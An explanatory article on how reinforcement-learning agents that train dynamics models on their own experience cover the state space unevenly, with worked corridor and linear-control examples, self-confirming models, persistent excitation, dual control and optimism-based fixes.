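# Sampling bias in self-generated training data: how an agent that learns a dynamics model from its own experience can fail to cover the state space

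## What does it mean for an agent to train a model on its own experience?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents, which are programs that act in an environment and adjust their behaviour based on what happens. Some agents control robots. Many learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and a proposed action. An agent can use this model to simulate a course of action before taking it. Control engineers call the task of learning such a model system identification, according to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Other authors use the terms forward model or, especially for large systems that work on images, world model.

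An agent usually collects the training data for its dynamics model itself, by acting and recording what happens. The data contain many examples from states the agent visits often and few or none from other states. A model trained on them tends to be accurate in the often-visited states and unreliable elsewhere, and routine testing on the same data will mostly miss the problem.

### States, actions and occupancy

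A state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, use a simple world in which a point moves inside a square. Its state is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Its actions are 121 possible accelerations, arranged on an 11 by 11 grid. The agent picks an action, the simulator runs for one step, and the point has a new position and velocity. The old state, the action and the new state together make one transition, and a dynamics model learns from many transitions.

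The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns each action a probability in each state. Once a policy is running, one can ask how the agent spends its time, and the answer is its occupancy. If an agent has taken $N$ steps and on $n(s,a)$ of them was in state $s$ and took action $a$, its occupancy of that pair is simply

$$d(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{N}.$$

Theorists mostly work with a discounted version, $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$, in which $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight and the factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares add up to one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call occupancy the policy's statistical "footprint". The same policy leaves a different footprint in a different environment.

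### Once round the loop

At the start the agent has no data and acts more or less at random. Each step yields a transition, which the agent stores in a replay buffer. The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the probability of the next states in the buffer, given the states and actions that came before. The agent may then use the model to search through imagined sequences of actions and carry out the beginning of the best one, or it may train a new policy by practising inside the model. Either way, it now behaves differently, so it reaches different states and collects different transitions. *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a cycle in which the improved policy generates the experience that improves the model.

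DreamerV3, a widely used system, runs this loop with a policy that learns only from imagined experience. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. In one of them, DreamerV3 draws training sequences from the buffer uniformly over records, so a state with a thousand records gets roughly a thousand times as much training as a state with one.

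An older design, Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, trains the policy on both real and imagined transitions. In the version described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each imagined run starts from a state the agent has already visited, so the imagined data still depends on where the agent has been.

This loop is now used well beyond toy environments. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a model trained on videos of people and then adapt it using the robot's own successes and failures. Their method raised success rates from 40% to 81% across seven real manipulation tasks. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), a language model likewise learns how the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban works from games it has played itself. It later performed substantially worse when the researchers replaced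 those games with games of random moves, so random behaviour does not necessarily produce good data.

### How this differs from learning on a fixed sample

The training step itself is ordinary supervised learning, with a state and action as input and the next state as the correct output. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that any supervised technique can therefore be used. But the survey defines the loss as an average over the state-action distribution of the policy that collected the data. This dependence on a policy distinguishes the problem from tasks such as classifying photographs.

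When an agent trains a model on its own experience, the model shapes the agent's policy, and the policy affects what data the agent collects next. Someone who trains a photograph classifier, by contrast, gathers the pictures beforehand and hopes that later ones will come from the same source. The classifier's mistakes don't affect which picture arrives next. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the controller and the source of the data "inextricably intertwined". In their helicopter example, engineers fit a model to flights near a desired path, perhaps those of an expert pilot. The controller they derive from it then strays off the path, into conditions for which the model had almost no examples, and flies badly.

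Chen and colleagues isolated the effect by training two DreamerV3 agents on a maze task. The first trained normally, and the second trained on the same batches of stored transitions in the same order. Only the random starting weights of their networks differed. The first agent reached the goal and the second did not, although such a change would hardly matter for an image classifier. The median cell on the first agent's final route had 650 visits in the buffer, compared with 37 for the second agent's route, so the buffer was a much poorer sample of where the second agent would go.

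The breadth of the policy that collects the data matters even when the amount of data stays the same. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two training sets that shared the same 200 expert demonstrations. One also had 1,000 episodes from an early version of a robot policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and the other had 1,000 episodes from the final, narrower version. The model trained on the more varied set predicted better at every horizon on both tasks. However, the test episodes came from the whole range of versions, so the test itself favoured breadth. A test on the final policy alone might have shown a smaller advantage, or none.

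### Two averages of the same errors

So the size of a model's error depends on how one weights the places where it errs. Write $e(s,a)$ for the error at a given state and action, meaning how far the predicted next state lies from the true one. Weighted by the agent's own occupancy, the average error is

$$E_{\text{own}} = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, e(s,a).$$

Weighted evenly over all pairs of state and action, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, it is

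$$E_{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|A|}\sum_{s,a} e(s,a).$$

Sampling bias, in the sense that matters here, is the gap between them:

$$E_{\text{even}} - E_{\text{own}} = \sum_{s,a}\left(\frac{1}{|S|\,|A|} - d(s,a)\right) e(s,a).$$

The gap is zero if the agent visits all states equally often, or if the model is equally wrong everywhere, however uneven the visits. It is large when the error is concentrated in states the agent rarely visits, and training on the agent's own experience tends to produce this pattern.

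Suppose a world has two regions. Region A holds 10% of the states and receives 95% of the visits, and the model's error there is 1%. Region B holds the other 90% of the states, receives 5% of the visits, and has an error of 40%. (Assume that every state offers the same actions and that the agent tries them equally often.) Then

$$E_{\text{own}} = 0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 2.95\%,$$

$$E_{\text{even}} = 0.10 \times 1\% + 0.90 \times 40\% = 36.1\%.$$

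The model is the same in both lines. Holding back part of the buffer as a test set, the standard precaution in machine learning, does not help, because 95% of the held-back transitions are also in region A. An engineer could still find the 40% error in region B by testing each region separately, but not if the agent had never entered region B. The average over the agent's own data would then be 1%, and the even average would be no better than before. *Deep SPI* (2025) makes the general point that a world model's accuracy can be guaranteed only on average over the stored data, and that in rarely visited regions the agent may "hallucinate" sequences of events that would not happen.

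Ross and Bagnell measure the mismatch between two distributions by the largest ratio between them, and that ratio can also bound the error here. Region B has 90% of the even weight and 5% of the visits, a ratio of 18, so the even error can be at most 18 times the agent's own error, or 53.1%. This is a weak bound, and it gets weaker as visits to region B decrease, because the ratio grows without limit. If the agent never visits region B, its own error does not limit the even error.

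Researchers who evaluate these models have to choose how much weight to give different states, even if they don't describe it that way. The main tests in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) use trajectories from a random policy because it visits a wide range of states. But each model's own controller stays within a narrower region, where it earns the task reward. The researchers therefore repeated their main analyses on trajectories from each model's own controller, though this meant that each model had a different test.

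An even average over the state space is not a neutral standard either, because in a continuous space "evenly" has no meaning until someone fixes the space's limits and the coordinates used to measure it. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's model needs to be accurate everywhere. Ma and colleagues observe that a car that stays on the road can do without a model of the rocks beside it.

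### Noise, and models that are too simple

Some of the model's errors in region B may have causes other than a lack of visits. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) separates three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. The first is randomness, since in some environments the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes. More data helps the model estimate the probabilities, but no model can predict which outcome will occur. The second is a finite dataset, in which some transitions are missing and others are too rare to show the underlying pattern. More data removes this uncertainty if it comes from the right places, so this is the source that depends on coverage. The third is that the model may belong to a class too simple to represent the true dynamics, which only a richer class can fix.

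Their demonstration of this last problem involves no sampling bias. They drew 5,000 training points evenly from an interval and trained neural networks to fit a wavy curve, $x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$. A network with three layers of 64 units learned the curve, but one with a single layer of 64 units could not follow it over the whole interval, even though both had the same number of examples from every part.

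*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks, makes the same distinction between failures of coverage and errors that arise despite adequate coverage. The two interact. If training gives every record equal weight, a model too simple to fit everything will fit regions with many records better than those with few, so the uneven data determine where its unavoidable errors fall. One way to check for this is to gather more transitions in region B and retrain. If the error there drops, the data were at least partly responsible.

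### The oracle dataset and two measures of coverage

Computing the even average requires evenly spread data, which an acting agent cannot collect because it starts each step wherever the previous one left it. With a simulator, researchers can collect such data by placing the system in evenly spaced states, trying every action in each, and recording what follows. Yu and colleagues built this kind of dataset, called an oracle dataset, for their moving point to compare self-taught models with a model trained on even data. It includes places that the forces in their world make practically unreachable for the agent. Ross and Bagnell note that even sampling often depends on being able to set the system to any state at will. Nobody can do that with a real helicopter, so an oracle dataset remains an ideal outside simulation.

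Coverage itself is easier to measure. Yu and colleagues divide the square into 50 by 50 cells and keep two scores. The coverage rate is the share of the 2,500 cells that the agent has visited at least once. It can only rise. The coverage entropy takes account of how often. If $p_i$ is the share of all visits that fell in cell $i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which reaches its maximum when every cell has the same number of visits and falls towards zero as the agent settles in one spot.

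Coverage rate and entropy can give very different results for the same data. Suppose the two-region world is divided into 100 equal cells, 10 in region A and 90 in region B, and the agent takes 10,000 steps, spread evenly within each region. Every cell in A gets 950 visits and every cell in B gets five or six. The coverage rate is 100%, but the entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is about 3.8 bits out of a possible 6.6. An agent would have about the same entropy if it divided its time equally among 14 cells and never visited the other 86.

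Yu and colleagues compute both scores from position alone, leaving out velocity and the agent's actions. Yet in five or six visits to a cell, an agent can try at most six of the 121 accelerations. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) shows the effect of thin action coverage in a small world of four rooms. With 150 expert trajectories, a world model predicted the expert's usual next move whatever action it received as input. With 300,000 trajectories from the same source, it responded to the action almost perfectly.

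## Why do some states take up most of an agent's visits?

An agent that ignores its model and chooses every action at random can still visit some states far more often than others. Yu and colleagues ran such an agent in their square world. It picked among the 121 accelerations with equal probability, but its positions were still uneven. The square contains an attractor, which pulls the moving point towards it, and several repellers, which push it away. The attractor captured the agent, which had no systematic way of getting out.

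### A corridor with a slope

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how strong this effect can be. A corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10, and its floor slopes down towards square 0. An agent taking random actions moves one square towards square 10 with probability 0.3 and one square towards square 0 with probability 0.7. If an end wall blocks the step, the agent stays where it is.

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of steps the agent spends in square $k$ over a long run. To find it, count how often the agent crosses the line between square $k$ and square $k+1$. It cannot cross outward twice without coming back in between, so the numbers of outward and inward crossings never differ by more than one. Outward crossings happen on 30% of the steps that begin in square $k$, and inward crossings on 70% of the steps that begin in square $k+1$. Over a long run, therefore,

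$$0.3\,\pi_k = 0.7\,\pi_{k+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_k = \pi_0\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^k.$$

Each square gets three sevenths of the visits of the square before it. The shares must add up to one, which fixes the first of them:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{1-\tfrac{3}{7}}{1-\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{11}} \approx 0.571, \qquad \pi_{10} = \pi_0\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{10} \approx 0.00012.$$

| Square | Share of visits | Expected visits in 30,000 steps |
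|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.1% | 17,144 |
| 1 | 24.5% | 7,348 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 3,149 |
| 5 | 0.83% | 248 |
| 8 | 0.065% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.012% | 3.6 |

If visits were spread evenly, each square would get about 2,727. Instead, the first three squares get 92% of the visits, and square 10 gets three or four on average. Those few visits tend to come close together, because an agent at the end wall often bumps into it and stays there. As a result, some runs of 30,000 steps never reach square 10.

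If the corridor runs from 0 to 20 instead, the expected number of visits to the last square in 30,000 steps is 0.00075. This is nearly 5,000 times fewer than in the shorter corridor, which is about half as long, because each extra square multiplies the share by another three sevenths. On a flat floor, where both directions have probability 0.5, every square gets the same share. Even on a gentle slope, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, square 0 of the shorter corridor gets more than seven times as many visits as square 10.

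### Walls, corners and crowded states

Obstacles can also hold an agent in place. In Yu and colleagues' world, the point loses its velocity when it hits the edge of the square. It can slide along the edge if it accelerates in that direction, but in a corner it can remain stuck until an action moves it out. Each step it spends there adds another record of the same place to the data.

Some states get many visits because many other states lead to them. In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) built random mazes of 36 rooms, with 30 portals in the walls that all lead to the same base room. An agent that wanders through such a maze keeps returning to that room. They also built worlds with 20 states and three actions, in which transitions are biased toward one state. Averaged over these worlds, a random step leads to that state about 22% of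 the time, compared with 5% if all 20 were equally likely. They call it an absorbing state, although the agent can leave it, whereas the stricter and more common use of the term means a state with no way out.

The third design, Dense Worlds, has ten states, and any action can lead to any of them. An agent acting at random learned almost as well there as one that could jump to any state at will, but it did clearly worse in the other two designs. The amount of sampling bias therefore depends heavily on the world the agent is in, and a method that does well in an easy world may not have been tested against the problem.

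Some rare states can only be reached through common ones. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) tested a method that seeks out rarely visited states within reach. In most of their environments, it spread visits more evenly as training went on. The exception was a pendulum, which needs several swings to build the momentum for its rarer configurations. Every attempt to reach one took the agent back through the same slow, low positions, and its visits became less evenly spread (the coverage entropy fell).

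### Random actions that cancel out

Even without slopes or obstacles, random actions explore slowly because later ones tend to undo earlier ones. Suppose an agent on an endless flat line takes $n$ steps $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its average squared distance from the start is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1+\dots+x_n)^2\big] = n + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j].$$

When the steps are independent, the terms in the sum are all zero, so the typical distance is $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 steps the agent is usually within about 10 squares of where it began, while an agent that always moved in the same direction would be 100 squares away. If each step tends to repeat the last, the terms are positive and the typical distance is larger.

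In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) argued that the standard ε-greedy method, in which the agent follows its policy but occasionally takes a single random action, explores poorly because it lacks this persistence. They repeated each random action for a random length of time, which was enough to improve exploration in a large set of environments.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, measured the effect by moving a simulated robot arm with random noise alone in 50-step episodes. The gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm per episode with white noise, where every step is independent, and 61.4 cm with red noise, where successive actions are strongly correlated. Each action had the same probability distribution in both cases, so the difference came from the order of the actions. But red noise has its own bias,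 because an arm that keeps moving one way can end up against the boundary of its workspace.

The choice of noise can determine whether an agent learns anything useful. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, which has to rock back and forth to gather speed. Correlated and independent noise earned almost the same reward when the car's actions were noise alone, but the learning algorithms succeeded only with the correlated noise.

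### Steps with no way back

A robot arm can push an object off a table and then be unable to pick it up. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) calls a state irreversible if it lies outside the connected part of the state space that contains the starting states. Once the agent enters such a state, all its further data come from outside the part where it started.

A small risk is enough if the agent runs for long. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that step $t$ takes the agent from a recoverable state into an irreversible one. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, write the probability that it is still safe after $T$ steps as

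$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

If the risk of being trapped is one in 10,000 at every step, the agent has about a 5% chance of avoiding it for 30,000 steps. As long as the risk stays above some fixed positive level, the agent is certain to be trapped eventually. It has a chance of never being trapped only if the risk falls towards zero fast enough, for example because the agent learns to keep away from the edge.

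Shaik and Venkataraman tested this on a simulated arm that moves objects around a table. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents trained without resets. It stayed at zero for agents whose environment was regularly reset. To check whether the cause was the irreversible fall or just the harder task, they put a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but the arm could always recover them, and no run ended with the object out of reach.

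Such failures can fill a large part of a dataset. Shaik and Venkataraman also released 44.9 million recorded transitions from eleven kinds of task, and 28.3% of them are irreversible failure states. An object lying on the floor produces nearly the same record at every step, so a model probably learns very little from many of these transitions.

### Starting points and resets

Most experiments divide an agent's experience into episodes. At the end of each one, the simulator or a person resets the agent to a starting state. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) points out that resets let the agent practise a task repeatedly from the same place and automatically get it out of problem regions. Resets also change the occupancy, because they return the agent to the same few states however far it has got.

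Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, include resets in the dynamics themselves. If $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state without resets, $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, and a reset happens with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the agent's next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\epsilon\,\rho(s') + (1-\epsilon)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

By one estimate, typical experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. A robot that needs help only every few hours or days would go 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

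In a flat corridor of 11 squares, random actions without resets give each square 9.1% of the visits. If resets return the agent to square 0 every 100 steps on average ($\epsilon = 0.01$), square 0 gets 14.5% and square 10 gets 6.3%. In the sloping corridor the same resets make little difference, because the slope already keeps the agent near square 0.

Resets to varied places can help much more. In 30,000 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$ there are about 300 resets. If each put the agent on a randomly chosen square of the sloping corridor, about 27 would land on square 10, which otherwise gets three or four visits. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* found a similar effect in a world of four rooms. Random actions produced the best training data when episodes began in evenly spread states but did much worse when every episode began in the same state, so much of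 the apparent strength of random exploration had come from the starting states.

The starting distribution matters even more when the agent cannot move between parts of the environment. In one of Yang and colleagues' environments, each episode begins in one of three isolated rooms, and one room is chosen less often than the other two. The agent cannot make up for the missing visits by walking there from another room.

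### What ergodicity promises

Researchers often assume that a world is ergodic, which Little and Sommer define to mean that for any two states, some policy will eventually take the agent from the first to the second. Sharma and colleagues call an environment reversible only if it has this property. Ergodicity rules out permanent traps, but it is a much weaker condition than it may sound.

Both corridors are ergodic, but the last square of the longer one still gets only an expected 0.00075 visits in 30,000 steps. Ergodicity means that the agent can reach that square, and that under random actions it will do so if it runs forever. It does not determine how soon this will happen or what share of the visits each state will get. Yu and colleagues similarly note that their random agent, which they ran for 30,000 steps, should explore further by chance if time is unlimited.

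Even in an ergodic environment, where every state can be reached under some policy, the agent's own policy may keep revisiting a few states. In an environment that is not ergodic, there can be states that no policy can reach from the agent's current state, though an oracle dataset can still include them.

### The policy as a second cause

If the corridor's floor were flat and the agent chose to step inward 70% of the time, it would visit each square as often as it does on the slope. A list of visited squares is therefore not enough to determine whether the slope or the policy was responsible.

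Rewards can produce policies that visit the same few states repeatedly. Suppose the corridor floor is flat, every action works as intended, and the agent earns a reward for reaching square 6, then starts again from square 0. Once it has learned the task, it walks straight to the goal every time. Each trip gives six transitions, one outward step from each of squares 0 to 5, so 30,000 steps contain 5,000 copies of each. These steps cover only six of the corridor's 22 combinations of square and action, with no inward steps and nothing from beyond the goal.

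*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* shows the same pattern in practice. Near-expert policies concentrated their data around successful runs of the task, while random policies spread theirs more widely. The effect should be strongest in tasks where success depends on doing almost exactly the right thing, because successful runs will contain few examples of anything else. Adding a little random noise to the policy makes the agent visit somewhat more states, but noise that is independent at each step mostly cancels out, so the agent rarely gets far from its usual path.

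A policy can also counteract the environment's effect on which states an agent visits. An agent rewarded for reaching square 10 of the sloping corridor would go there far more often than a random agent, if it had enough control over its movement. It would then have plenty of data about the steep end of the corridor, but mainly about the one action that takes it uphill.

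## Can a wrong model keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it?

An agent that plans with its model takes the actions that the model predicts will turn out best. If the model wrongly predicts a bad result for some action, the agent avoids it and collects no data about it. The error can then last indefinitely, even if the agent retrains the model after every step. The error is also hard to notice, because the model may correctly predict the results of every action the agent does take.

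### A model that confirms itself

Take a system whose state is a single number $x$, such as the distance of a cart from its proper place. The action $u$ is also a number, and the next state is

$$x' = x + u + \text{noise}.$$

The agent chooses $u$ to minimise the expected value of $x'^2 + u^2$ one step ahead, which penalises both distance from zero and large actions. It models the system as $x' = ax + bu + \text{noise}$ and has to estimate $a$ and $b$, whose true values are both 1.

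Apart from a constant that comes from the noise, a model predicts a cost of $(ax+bu)^2 + u^2$. This is smallest when

$$u = -kx, \qquad k = \frac{ab}{b^2+1}.$$

With the true values, $k = 0.5$. Suppose the agent instead estimates $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.25$. The model then greatly underestimates the effect of actions, and $k = 0.2$. Under this rule the model predicts an average next state of $0.85x - 0.25 \times 0.2x = 0.8x$. The real system gives $x - 0.2x$, which is also $0.8x$, so the agent cannot detect the error from its data, however long it follows the rule.

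| Rule | Real next state | Predicted next state | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.2x$ | $0.8x$ | $0.8x$ | $0.68x^2$ | $0.68x^2$ |
| $u = -0.5x$ | $0.5x$ | $0.725x$ | $0.50x^2$ | $0.776x^2$ |

The model correctly predicts the cost of the agent's own rule but wrongly predicts that the better rule would have a higher cost, so the agent has no reason to try it. Over a long run, the loss is larger than the table indicates, because weak control lets $x$ drift further from zero. If the noise has variance 1, the average cost per step is 2.89 under the agent's rule and 1.67 under the better one.

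Noise carries the agent through a wide range of states $x$, but the agent takes only one action in each state. All its data therefore lie on the line $u = -0.2x$, where the model has no error.

Every $k$ between 0 and 1 has exactly one self-confirming model, with $b = k/(1-k)$ and $a = 1-k+bk$. For $k = 0.8$, that model has $a = 3.4$ and $b = 4$. It overestimates the effect of actions and also leads to a cost of $0.68x^2$. The true model is the self-confirming one only at $k = 0.5$, so in this system an agent that has settled on the best rule must also have the right model. According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), however, good control of a linear system is enough for correct estimates only if the matrix that carries the state forward has full rank, meaning that no part of the state drops out from one step to the next.

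### How an agent settles on the wrong model

Suppose the agent considers only two models, the true one and the wrong one above, and always uses the one that gives a higher probability to the data it has collected so far. It starts at $x = 1$ with the correct rule, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The true model predicts a next state of 0.5 and the wrong one predicts 0.725. If the noise pushes the next state above the midpoint, 0.6125, which has about a 46% chance of happening, the agent will use the wrong model.

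Once the wrong model leads, the agent follows that model's rule, under which both models assign the same probability to every new observation, so the wrong model keeps its lead forever. While the true model leads, new data can still distinguish the two, and a run of misleading observations can switch the agent to the wrong model.

Control engineers use the term certainty equivalence for planning with the current best estimate as if it were the truth. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out where this leads when there are finitely many candidate models. (A controlled Markov chain is a system whose next state depends, with some randomness, only on the current state and action.) They proved that the estimate settles. Write $\hat p$ for the final estimate, $\hat\pi$ for the rule that goes with it and $p$ for the truth. If the agent keeps visiting every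 state, then

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat\pi(s)) = p(s' \mid s, \hat\pi(s)) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

The final estimate is thus correct about the action the agent takes in each state, but it can be wrong about all the others. Theorists call this closed-loop identification, because the rule chooses each action based on the state, and the data show only how the resulting loop behaves. Much the same problem arises with a continuous range of models. Exploration stops as the estimates and the rule settle, according to *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022).

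Mandl gave a condition in 1974 that rules out this problem. As Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, any two candidate models must make different predictions for every state and action, so that whatever the agent does helps to tell them apart. This condition is very strict. The two models above fail it because they agree whenever $u = -0.2x$. Even a choice between two slot machines fails it, since playing one reveals nothing about the other.

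### Small random changes to the action

Adding a small random number $e$ to each action, so that $u = -0.2x + e$, lets the agent collect data that can correct the self-confirming model. The wrong model now predicts $0.8x + 0.25e$, while the real system gives $0.8x + e$ on average, so the predictions differ from the data by $0.75e$ on average.

The error may take many steps to detect. If $e$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the noise's, a single step gives almost no information about $b$. But the noise averages out, and after $N$ steps the standard error of the estimate of $b$ is about $1/(0.1\sqrt{N})$. After 10,000 steps this is 0.1, so the old estimate of 0.25 is 7.5 standard errors from the true value.

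In system identification, the condition that the signals must meet is persistent excitation: they have to keep varying in enough independent ways for the data to determine every parameter. For the two parameters here, one can check it with a matrix of average products,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[x^2] & \mathbb{E}[xu] \\ \mathbb{E}[xu] & \mathbb{E}[u^2] \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[e^2].$$

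Without the random changes, the determinant is zero, so infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ fit the data equally well. Any random change, however small, makes the determinant positive.

Varying the actions does not by itself make the data informative. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024), a set of lecture notes from the Danish university department DTU Compute, warns that an experiment can be uninformative even with a persistently exciting input if the controller is too simple. This happens in the example, where $u$ never stops varying but is always the same multiple of $x$. Besides a separate probing signal, the notes recommend nonlinear or more complex controllers, which do not make the action a fixed multiple of the state.

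*Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) describes which errors remain when excitation is incomplete. It divides the combinations of parameters into excited directions, where information grows without limit, and unexcited ones, where it stays finite. The error that remains in the long run lies entirely in the unexcited directions. The wrong model's errors, $-0.15$ in $a$ and $-0.75$ in $b$, lie in an unexcited direction because they cancel out when $u = -0.2x$.

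Ross and Bagnell object that the guarantees for persistent excitation assume the model class includes the true system, so they do not hold when the class is too simple.

### Steering and probing at once

In the example, the random changes add about 0.04 to the average cost of each step, or about 390 over 10,000 steps. Switching to the better rule saves 1.22 per step, which makes up for this in about 320 steps. Stronger changes over a shorter period would add about the same total cost for the same precision. An agent with only ten steps left would do better to keep its wrong model. An agent that minimises only the cost of the next step, as this one does, never has a reason to accept a higher cost now to gain information.

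The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum gave the classic early statement of this problem in 1960 and named it dual control. Each action must both steer the system and reveal how it behaves, but the action that steers best often reveals little. In principle, an agent can treat its own knowledge as part of the state and judge each action by its immediate effect on performance and by how much the information it reveals will improve all later performance. It then gives up some immediate performance for information exactly when the expected later improvement is larger. But there are so many possible states of knowledge that nobody can compute this solution except in very small problems. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the usual compromise, in which engineers first look for a controller that keeps the system stable rather than an optimal one.

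An agent's regret is its total extra cost compared with an agent that knows the true system. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, summarise what is known about regret for linear systems with quadratic costs. Adding random noise to the actions keeps regret over $T$ steps to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, and in the worst case no method does better. A run 100 times as long then has about 10 times the regret, so the average regret per step shrinks.

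Some errors are harmless, however, and an agent need not correct them. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, found that for systems close to a known model, regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ if the models that look the same under the best rule also have it as their best rule. Otherwise, $\sqrt{T}$ growth is unavoidable.

The example is on the bad side of this boundary, but it would be on the good side if effort were not penalized. The agent would then use $u = -(a/b)x$ and predict an average next state of zero. If that prediction agrees with the data, $a$ must equal $b$, so the agent uses the best rule, $u = -x$. A model with $a = b = 0.5$ is still wrong, but the agent loses nothing by using it. For such cases, Vignola and colleagues proved that after a short initial exploration phase, regret grows no faster than $(\log T)^2$ without any further random changes.

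This is reassuring for an agent with one fixed task. But the same model would mislead an agent that later had to decide whether to act, because the model predicts that $x$ halves without any action, when $x$ actually stays constant.

### Why pessimism outlasts optimism

The self-confirming model in the example is pessimistic. It predicts that the best possible cost is $0.68x^2$, when the agent could achieve $0.50x^2$. Kumar and Becker noticed that the error always goes in this direction. In the account by Mete and colleagues, $J^*(\hat p)$ is the highest long-run reward that the final model predicts for any rule, $J(p,\hat\pi)$ is the reward that the agent really gets, and $J^*(p)$ is the best it could get. Then

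$$J^*(\hat p) = J(p,\hat\pi) \le J^*(p).$$

The equality holds because the final model is right about the rule the agent follows, and the inequality holds because no rule earns more reward than the best one. An agent that has settled can therefore underestimate the best achievable reward but not overestimate it.

An optimistic model soon runs into evidence against it. The values $a = 1.2$ and $b = 2$ fit the data from the rule $u = -0.2x$ just as well as the true values do, since $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$. This model predicts a best cost of only $0.288x^2$ and leads to $k = 0.48$. The agent now expects an average next state of $0.24x$ and gets $0.52x$ instead. Together with the old data, the new data determine both parameters:

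$$a - 0.2b = 0.8, \qquad a - 0.48b = 0.52, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = b = 1.$$

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, turned this into a repair. Their agent chooses the model that maximises

$$\log(\text{probability of the data}) + w(t)\,J^*(\text{model}),$$

which gives a bonus to models that promise a high reward. The weight $w(t)$ grows without limit, so the bonus eventually decides between models that fit equally well. But it grows more slowly than the number of observations, so it cannot protect a model that the data keep contradicting. In the long run the agent's average cost equals the best that anyone could achieve with full knowledge of the system. Researchers now call the principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, and many planning methods use it.

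Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, applied the idea to DreamerV3. They point out that DreamerV3 trains its model and policy separately, which resembles certainty equivalence. Their version adds a term to the training loss that pushes imagined transitions towards high rewards. On Atari100K, a set of video games with a limit of 100,000 steps of play, the mean score rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, the new version only matched the original's score. Game scores are also indirect evidence, because an agent can play better without modelling the states it rarely visits more accurately.

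### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) described the same asymmetry in how people and organisations learn. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they called it the hot stove effect, after a cat in Mark Twain that sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on one, even a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

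The effect also distorts a dynamics model. Suppose an agent on a line earns a reward for moving right. It can stay put or jump, and a jump moves it one square left or right with equal probability. It estimates the average movement from its own jumps and keeps jumping until the estimate is negative. Half of these agents stop after the first jump, with a model that predicts every jump will move them one square left. Only about 8% are still jumping after 100 jumps, and all of them eventually stop. Their final estimates average $-0.57$, although the true average movement is zero.

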